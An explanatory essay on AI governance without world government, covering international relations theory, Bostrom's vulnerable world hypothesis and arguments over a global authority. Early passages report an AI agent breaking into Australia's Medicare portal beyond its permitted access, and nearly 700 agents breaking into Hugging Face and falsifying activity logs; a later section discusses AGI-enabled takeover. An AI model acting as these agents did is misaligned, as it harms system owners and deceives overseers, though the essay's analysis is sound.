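# Steering dangerous technology without a world government

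## What it means that there is no world government

The United Nations has 193 member states, and no government has authority over them all. Each state makes law for its own territory. When a technology built in one country does harm in another, the two governments must settle the matter between themselves or leave it unsettled. Scholars of international relations have studied this arrangement mostly in the context of war, trade and pollution. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same difficulty, which a fairly small incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates well.

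### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 researchers at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, set an AI agent to look up public spending on medicines. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. This one ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it went on to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It sent commands through the portal's public reporting page, without an account or password, and the server carried them out. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, drew from documents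 tabled in parliament, puts the intrusion between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs, and told Australia on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The notice was emailed to an address where the public reports security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, first saw it a day and a half later. It took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) records that he had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the delay and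 the choice of mailbox.

Australia could examine its own server, question the company and change its own law, and it did or began to do all three. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's head of strategy, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney in October that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he added that new monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. But no law required OpenAI to tell anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to give notice, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. In November the federal police said they had received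 no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

A review by Australian agencies produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November. Ministers spoke of compulsory reporting, but the recommendation was only that the government should "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another suggestion was a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government has not published the full report, so outsiders know little of the findings. Albanese suggested that the reason was national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The reviewers found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data, according to a trade press article, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*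 The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report also showed that Australia's cyber defences were really good. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the government learned of the breach from the agent's owner.

The lack of a world government explains only part of this case. The damage was slight, the gap in the law was partly Australia's own, and a global authority would not have opened the email sooner. In future, Australia's planned regulator would be able to fine any company at the forefront of AI that wants to operate in the country, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). But a company can choose not to operate there, and OpenAI, in the United States, controlled the decisions that might have prevented the intrusion (which safeguards to leave off, what to connect to the internet, how closely to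 watch). Australian officials could not enter its offices, inspect the model or order the testing to stop. American authorities might have done so, but they do not answer to the Australian government, and there was no body with authority over both countries that Australia could ask for an order.

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs of their activity, according to Reuters reporting cited by Voice of America. A United Nations scientific panel called the break-in "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

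### Anarchy, and the authority that does exist

A state is sovereign when it has the final say within its own territory and owes obedience to nobody outside it. If every state is sovereign, there is no authority above states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. They mean only that nobody above a state can make it keep a promise, not that relations between states are disorderly. Aircraft cross borders safely every day under common rules, and states keep a great many of their promises.

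A world government would end anarchy in this sense, because it would be a single authority able to make binding rules for every state and enforce them. Global governance is looser. It consists of the treaties, institutions and norms by which states regulate what they share, and the world already has plenty of it. For example, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has begun work on standards for how AI agents prove their identity. As Biometric Update points out, a standard can specify what evidence an agent must leave behind, but not who has to comply, who inspects or what the penalty is. Each government decides those things for itself.

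Most international rules come from treaties, and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, so they could build such weapons without breaking it. Customary law grows out of what states do and accept as law. Some of its rules bind states that have signed nothing, but these are few and general. The European Union comes closest to an exception, since on many subjects a majority of its governments can bind the rest. But its members all joined by treaty and may leave, as Britain did in 2020.

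The UN Security Council has only fifteen members, but the UN Charter requires every member state of the UN to carry out its decisions, including those the state had no part in making. In 2004 the Council used this power to require all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is about as close to world legislation as anyone has come. But a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The Council has no army or police force of its own, so it depends on member states to apply its sanctions and supply its troops.

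A small state can win a legal case against a large one and still be unable to enforce the ruling, as Nicaragua found. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Australia, a close American ally with a much milder complaint, was never likely to take the United States to court. If it had, it would have faced the awkward legal question of whether the United States is responsible for what a private company's software does, and then the same veto.

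### Who holds the technology

The United States and China, two of the five states with a veto, also lead in frontier AI. Chatham House, a research institute in London, judges that they are far ahead of everyone else and together outspend the rest of the world. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time, so a frontier model may be ordinary a year later.

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has demonstrated such a system. The current American administration makes the term less clear by using "super intelligence" for AI in general, as in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" it agreed on with China in September 2026.

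Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output on vast amounts of data improves. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors designed to do very many simple calculations at once. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply, at 10²⁵ FLOP. A leading chip of 2023 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP each second. One such chip would need about three centuries to reach the threshold, while ten thousand would need twelve days at full speed and somewhat longer in practice. Governments are interested in chips because ten thousand of them fill a building and have to be manufactured, whereas ideas are hard to count and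 easy to copy.

Advanced AI depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a handful of others, several of them Chinese, build the models. Chatham House observes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions, and governments mostly lack the computers, experts and legal powers to check those companies' models for themselves. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

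Because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, an agreement that actually bound both countries' companies would cover most of it, and it is easier to get two governments to negotiate than two hundred. But each is strong enough to refuse, and an agreement without them would cover very little of the frontier, however many others signed. When 22 leaders called for control of frontier models in September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese leader was among them.

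### Why rivals who want safety may not get it

Even if an accident with AI would hurt everyone, some parties may not take care to avoid one. The standard reason is the collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would gain if all contributed.

Suppose two states each have a company about to release a powerful new model. Six more months of testing would make a serious accident less likely, and an accident in either country would hurt both. But a state that orders the delay alone removes only its own share of the danger and gives its rival a six-month lead. Skipping the tests looks better whatever the rival does, because the state can get ahead if the rival tests and avoids falling behind if the rival doesn't. So both states skip the tests and end up worse off than if both had waited.

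Within a country, the legislature can require two competing companies to test their technology and fine either one that doesn't, so neither loses ground to the other by testing. Two states have no legislature above them, but they can still make a self-enforcing agreement, which each keeps out of its own interest, perhaps because each knows that if it cheats, the other will stop testing too. Such an agreement works only if cheating is discovered in time, which is why much of the debate about AI concerns verification, the means by which parties check on one another.

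The example also depends on how likely and how bad each state thinks an accident in its own laboratories would be. If a state thinks the risk is great enough, it will test regardless of what its rival does, and the problem disappears. Much of the disagreement over AI comes from differences in how dangerous governments believe their own systems are and how much they believe a lead is worth.

The security dilemma can trap even states that don't want to get ahead. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a state might build an AI system to find the holes in its own government's software before an enemy does. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, drew much the same lesson from the Medicare affair. But a system that can find holes in one country's software can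 find them in another's. A neighbour can see the capability but not the intention, so it builds its own system, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both states end up spending a fortune without becoming safer.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Software that searches for flaws fits at least the second condition well.

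Security dilemmas and collective action problems need different remedies. States in a security dilemma want only to be safe, so good evidence of each other's intentions can calm them. In a collective action problem, each side has a real incentive to cheat and may do so even if it understands the other perfectly. A rivalry can also be neither. Chatham House describes the prize in the American–Chinese contest as an advantage that no rival could match, and a government that wants that advantage for its own sake is not acting out of a misunderstanding.

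### The question and the evidence

Philosophers have asked whether rivals can, even in principle, keep a dangerous technology safe with no authority above them. Some, including Nick Bostrom, see the lack of such an authority as a danger to humanity, while others think a world government would be a greater danger. Mathematical models make the reasoning about the two states and their tests exact. This shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on, but not whether those assumptions are true. Experiments and war games put real people in the rivals' position, with small or imaginary stakes.

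The history of nuclear, biological and other dangerous technologies involves real stakes but offers only a few cases, each with its own peculiarities. Statistical studies cover many more treaties, but states tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do, so good compliance may be weak evidence of what the treaty itself achieved. For AI, there are draft agreements, technical work on how to check compliance, surveys of what experts and the public would accept, and a short record of what governments and companies have done, including a few pauses in development. All of this evidence is indirect, because no rival states have yet had to hold back from building a superintelligence that they believed to be within reach.

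## Philosophical arguments for and against a global authority

### The atomic-age argument

Soon after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, several prominent scientists and philosophers concluded that it had become too dangerous for the world to remain divided into sovereign states. In The Atlantic that November, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found a world government and hand over all their military strength to it. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1946 that only an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. For a time he was even willing for the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join.

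The nuclear argument for a global authority is that sovereign states sooner or later go to war, a great war would now be an atomic one, and no state will give up its bombs while a rival may be keeping some, so an authority above the states has to hold the weapons. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, count the American political theorist James Burnham among the "nuclear one-worlders" who made this argument. Burnham thought in 1947 that the only alternatives were the destruction of civilisation and a world empire with an absolute monopoly of nuclear weapons.

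Neither has happened. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since Nagasaki. That record counts against Burnham, but how much depends on how far it was due to luck. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) collects some estimates of the risk of nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to one at between one in three and one in two, and a 2013 study of near misses gave the superpowers less than a 50% chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the danger was always very low.

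### Singletons

Bostrom had already put the one-worlders' question in a more general form. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all be singletons. Bostrom also includes a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and it might come to coordinate the whole world with nobody in charge.

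All singletons can solve global coordination problems. They could, for instance, stop arms races or prevent a small group from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form a singleton, partly because the largest political units have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states.

The concept of a singleton is so broad that an argument for one may not support a world government. Even if a singleton could end an arms race, it could be a universal moral code, which would work as well as a world government and looks more like a very successful treaty.

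### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

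Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive such devastation, but a 15% death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of population.

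The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. States cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

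This idea is broader than anarchy in international relations because it includes states' incomplete control over people within their borders, as well as the lack of control over states themselves. For example, murders still happen even though every country forbids murder.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, each with an example. In his Type-1 example, "easy nukes", the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, which would spread the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the students will try to guess the reason. Eventually the method reaches someone in the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, and then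 hundreds of them learn it. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make for reasons unrelated to policy.

Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other in this type. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

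In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's missile submarines in one attack, so each could retaliate. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would survive more or less intact and the other would not, so two governments that both wanted peace might still rush into war out of fear. He suggests that biological weapons, drone swarms or AI could create a similar situation. In a note, he describes a leading AI developer that must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

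In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), the harm comes from many people's small contributions rather than from a powerful actor. Bostrom supposes that greenhouse gases heated the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Each driver or factory owner would still gain by emitting a little more.

Finally, in "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into a different form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In a Type-0 case, even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead, because they would all have made the same mistake.

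### Four ways to stabilise the world

Since the hypothesis depends on technology continuing to develop and on the three features persisting, Bostrom considers changing each in turn.

Stopping technology altogether is hardly realistic, and Nick Bostrom thinks it would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe. Governments and scientists could still delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gains time, but it does not help where no good defence exists.

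Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, so he spreads the probability evenly over powers of ten, treating the number needed as about equally likely to be around one, ten, a hundred or a thousand. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of the range if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and a twentieth if it covers six. Changing motives is more promising against a safe first strike, where a more peaceful attitude in two governments could make a great difference.

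That leaves preventive policing and global governance. For the former, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, ironically named a "freedom tag". AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He reckons that at about $140 per person a year the system would cost less than 1% of world output. By effective global governance he means an ability to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to refuse. The two remedies suit different dangers:

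| Type of vulnerability | Source of the danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | A few people with destructive motives | Preventive policing, with global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | States or other powerful actors with strong incentives | Global governance; better policing at home might even make matters worse |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Global governance to make every state regulate; intensive policing only in special cases |
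| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | An honest mistake | More caution and better risk assessment, if no less cautious actor follows |

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building these capacities. A blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's results within days of publication, but a surveillance system or an international institution takes years to set up.

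### From a vulnerable world to a world government

The full argument for a global authority needs more than the hypothesis. It can be set out like this:

1. Technological development will continue.
2. If it continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic default condition.
3. In some of these cases only effective global governance could prevent the devastation, because states would have reasons to use the technology or to leave it unpoliced.
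4. Only a single authority above states could provide governance that effective.
5. The devastation is a greater danger than the authority would be.
6. Therefore the world should establish a single authority above states.

The one-worlders accepted all of this, with the atomic bomb as the technology, but Bostrom accepts much less. He argues for the third premise but treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says global governance could come from strong multilateral institutions or from one dominant superpower, and he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for more global governance and surveillance, to be weighed against other reasons.

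### Is there a black ball?

Nobody has shown that technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely. Three of Bostrom's four examples describe a world with different physics, engineering or climate from ours, and physicists think the fourth has a negligible chance of happening. The examples do show that people have not always controlled how dangerous their discoveries turned out to be. Szilard could not have known in 1933 whether nuclear bombs would be easy to make. This suggests that the next discovery might be worse, but not that devastation is extremely likely.

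The urn metaphor makes this step look easier than it is. If every draw had the same independent chance of producing a black ball, say one in a thousand, the chance of making 5,000 draws without one would be under 1%, and with enough draws disaster would be practically certain. But this assumes that the chance is above zero and doesn't shrink as people learn, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that one invention cannot make another less dangerous. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that really good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. This is consistent with Bostrom's view that a vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. The outcome then depends on whether the protection arrives before the weapon, which the urn metaphor doesn't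 address.

The closest thing to real evidence concerns the safe first strike. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time during the Cold War the navy knew exactly where every Soviet submarine was. If so, one of the main obstacles to a first strike was much weaker than most people believed, yet the United States did not strike. This may mean that the world came closer to disaster than people knew, or that being able to get away with an attack is not enough to make a government launch one.

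The hypothesis also gives no date for what technology will do beyond "at some point", so a century without a catastrophe would hardly count against it. A government that accepted the hypothesis would still not know which technology to worry about.

### Competition without a catastrophe

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reached a related conclusion without relying on a black ball. He is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided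 that humanity should farm. Assadi suggests that future digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might compete in the same way, until the most productive had crowded out the rest.

He finds three conditions that could prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let states agree not to adopt them.
- Strong defensive advantage could make each community so easy to defend that it could ignore what its neighbours were doing.

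If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone who gives each an even chance of appearing, given that the ones before it have not, must therefore accept at least a one in eight chance of an evolutionary future. The chance could be higher, because a world government might choose badly or fall apart. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the earth will support life.

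Competition does not always prevent countries from adopting policies that hurt their economies. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer, apparently at some economic cost. He suspects that countries have this freedom because of modern wealth and rapid technological change, and that it may not last.

Two other entries on Assadi's list, defensive advantage and multilateral coordination, are important to the argument about world government. Defensive advantage is of limited use against a black ball, since a community that can repel an army may still suffer from a pandemic or its neighbour's emissions. Multilateral coordination is a more serious alternative to world government.

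### Coordination without a government

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that managed shared resources without either. In one case that Assadi retells, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divide the sea into numbered spots, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. They drew lots for the spots and each moved along by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

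Political scientists call such arrangements polycentric, meaning that several decision-making centres work alongside one another with none in overall charge. The example disproves the general claim that coordination requires a government. It is less clear that states could coordinate in this way to control a black ball. A fisher could easily see a boat in the wrong place, and if somebody cheated, the others lost a day's catch and could respond the next morning. The fishers also lived under the Turkish state, which would have intervened if they had settled their disputes with guns. States have no higher authority to protect them from one another, and a single hidden violation could be fatal.

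The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a different alternative for nuclear weapons. As Jebari and Adler explain, he would have states reduce their weapons, separate the parts and slow down the procedures for using them, so that nobody could launch an attack without the agreement of several independent authorities. He rejects a world state that would take control of the means of destruction itself. Deudney calls his proposal republican because it extends to the whole world a republic's principle that nobody should have unchecked power, including whoever provides security.

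His scheme depends on how quickly a state can rearm. If a state needs months to reassemble its weapons, the others have months to notice and respond. A copied computer program or a stolen pathogen might leave them a few hours. A world government would have the same problem, though, because it could not stop a secret laboratory it had failed to find. Its advantages over a treaty would be the power to inspect a country without permission and to punish even a powerful offender.

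The line between a single world state and several separate states is also unclear. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when a weak confederation joined the former colonies. He says a similar confederation of the whole world would be just as hard to classify.

So the fourth premise, that only a single authority could provide effective governance, is much too strong as a general claim. It is most plausible where violations are quick, hidden and disastrous. Bostrom can reply that rivals have often failed even under easier conditions. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and would have saved trillions of dollars by disarming, but they made only limited cuts to their arsenals.

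### Will a global authority come anyway?

Jebari and Adler, writing for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, draw on the three main schools of thought in international relations to argue that a "world system of governance" is likely to emerge if humanity doesn't go extinct first. They use the term for any set of global institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war, settles disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state or a close union of sovereign states.

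Realists hold that states have no authority above them and so put their own security first. Some, including Burnham and Deudney, argue that nuclear weapons changed what security requires, because even a small state can now destroy a large one and no state can protect itself alone.

Constructivists give more weight to ideas such as honour and identity. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, sometimes more than they want to be safe. A state that denies others this recognition will face resistance, and one that grants it can later withdraw it. Wendt concludes that only a world state could guarantee recognition permanently, and guesses that one will form in about 200 years.

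Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until war between states becomes practically impossible, as it has between France and Germany. As evidence of this trend, Jebari and Adler cite the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Criminal Court and the rise in world trade from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022.

The three theories predict different outcomes, which makes having three of them less reassuring than it sounds. Wendt thinks anything short of a world state will eventually break down, including the liberals' union and Deudney's system of restraints. Deudney thinks a world state is the wrong way to provide security. Jebari and Adler say they are agnostic about which version will emerge, but if one theory is right, the others' predictions are mostly wrong and cannot add to its probability. The institutions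 they mention are also weakest over the countries that matter most here, since neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court.

John Mearsheimer, a realist of a different kind, rejects the conclusion altogether, arguing that institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states and that oceans prevent any one country from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that long-range drones, nuclear-powered fleets and cyber weapons have made oceans less of an obstacle, but they leave it to the liberals to answer his point about institutions.

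Jebari and Adler reply more convincingly to the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that a world government would care about human extinction only about 20 times as much as the American government does, because it would answer to all of humanity instead of about 4%. They say the real benefit would come from less war and fewer arms races, however much the leaders cared. But they define their system as one that reduces war and helps states cooperate, so it is not surprising that it would make the world safer.

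Even if they are right, a union that takes two centuries to form would be too late for a technology that arrives in two decades. They also try to show that the system would be stable, but stability is desirable only if the system is good.

### Despotism and permanence

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a world republic was the rational goal but that states would not accept one, so he recommended a voluntary federation that they could leave. He considered even separate, hostile states better than a single power that had absorbed the rest, because he believed that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

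Kant was describing an empire that absorbs its neighbours, and a federation that left most matters to its members might be quite different. His point about size is also much less convincing now. India's government rules more people than were alive when he wrote, and India is still a democracy, if an imperfect one.

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world despotism might never collapse. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) sets out the case at length, but he previewed it in a post on Econlib (2005). There he observed that the worst totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China returned to something like normal life after Mao. But a future regime might not have to face the death of its leader or the example of freer countries next door. In a later Econlib post (2008), he quoted his estimate of a 5% chance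 that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. He also warned that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could prepare the way for this one.

Assadi, writing about a different subject, suggests that humanity might keep control of its future with AI systems whose goals never change, or with leaders who no longer die of old age. Both would also be extremely useful to a tyrant, so his work makes the danger easier to see.

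The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who does not defend national sovereignty for its own sake, adds an objection that applies to ordinary bad government as well as tyranny. According to the Cato Institute edition's summary, *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin 2017) argues that people can now escape bad policies by moving to another country, but would have nowhere to go under a world government. Somin also expects voters to know even less about a world government than about their national ones.

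Bostrom concedes most of this. In his 2005 essay he wrote that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run country may lose people to its neighbours, copy their successes or be invaded, but none of that can happen to a singleton, which has no neighbours. In 2019 he added that a surveillance system built for emergencies could become "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for somebody to use for repression.

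Bostrom answers that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could still compare them and move. The designers of a surveillance system could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used it. A carefully planned system might even lower the risk of tyranny, by keeping frightened governments from building a worse one during a crisis. But all of these safeguards depend on the authority continuing to respect them, and Bostrom defined that authority as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy.

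Speaking to an audience he considered too libertarian, the sociologist James Hughes said that anarchy has risks, just as government does (*Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, 2008). That is fair, so the fear of tyranny cannot settle the matter by itself.

### A world government that nobody planned

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that a global authority might appear without anybody deciding to create one. The argument begins with the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human work at least as well as people can. Those in charge must decide whom the system should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence, the board might be able to automate the economy, raise an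 army of machines, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Nobody could force the board to give up this power, though it could choose to.

All this assumes that people can make AGI do what they want, and that progress after AGI is very fast, lasts a long time and happens within a single project. Forethought says we cannot rule this out, but also that bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch up.

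Forethought's argument has some historical support. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar leap from 15% might take a country to 95%. But Britain never conquered the other great powers, and even 95% might not be enough to rule the rest of the world. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than that would suggest. To rule other countries, a superintelligent project would first have to neutralise their weapons.

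Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government can watch it and, if necessary, take it over. A government's project would be harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or cut off essential parts for making chips. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain. Yet Forethought thinks the risk of an accidental world government makes a coalition of democracies more desirable, because several governments could resist a member that turned authoritarian. It would accept a greater chance of a world government to reduce the chance of a dictatorship. The coalition's rules would be temporary, and its members would renegotiate them later. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and says it holds these implications weakly.

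If Forethought is right, countries that refuse to set up a global authority may still get one, on worse terms. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2005 that a singleton formed in advance might share the benefits more fairly than one that grew out of somebody's technological lead. But any government could use the same reasoning to justify establishing a global authority before others do, much as Russell once justified threatening the Soviet Union. Forethought itself warns that countries outside the project might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

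### Illustration: how much risk of tyranny is worth taking?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that without a global authority the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and that with one it falls to 4%. The authority brings its own danger, a probability *q* that it becomes a permanent tyranny. Count the harm of the catastrophe as 1 and the harm of the tyranny as *k*, so that *k* = 2 means that tyranny is twice as bad. The expected harm is 0.10 without the authority and 0.04 + *qk* with it. The two are equal when

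*q* = 0.06 ÷ *k*

If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the world is better off without the authority when the chance of tyranny is above 6%. If tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe, that threshold falls to 3%.

The calculation leaves out the authority's other benefits and drawbacks. *q* should include only the risk of tyranny that the authority adds, because tyranny could also arise without one, as in Forethought's scenario.

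Caplan's 5% falls between the two thresholds, but the answer depends on more than how bad tyranny is. It also depends on how much a deliberately created authority would add to the risk, which Caplan's figure does not isolate because it covers every route to a lasting world tyranny over a thousand years. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, addresses this more directly, guessing that if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two would be "far less than 50%". That estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, because it is consistent with both 2% and 20%, which give opposite answers.

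The value of *k* depends on the catastrophe. Civilisation could recover from losing 15% of humanity, as it recovered from the Black Death, but a permanent tyranny by definition never ends. *k* may therefore be well above 2 under Bostrom's definition of devastation. If the catastrophe is extinction, many people would put *k* below 1, because those living under a tyranny would at least be alive.

Philosophers cannot establish these numbers by argument alone. They can't show that way that an authority would reduce the risk from 10% to 4% rather than only to 9%, in which case the break-even chance of tyranny would fall to 1% even if the two outcomes were equally bad. The formula also leaves out consent. The people who set up the authority would be accepting the risk of tyranny on behalf of everyone born after them, and some philosophers would say they had no right to do that, whatever the result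 of the formula.

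## Mathematical models of races and agreements between rivals

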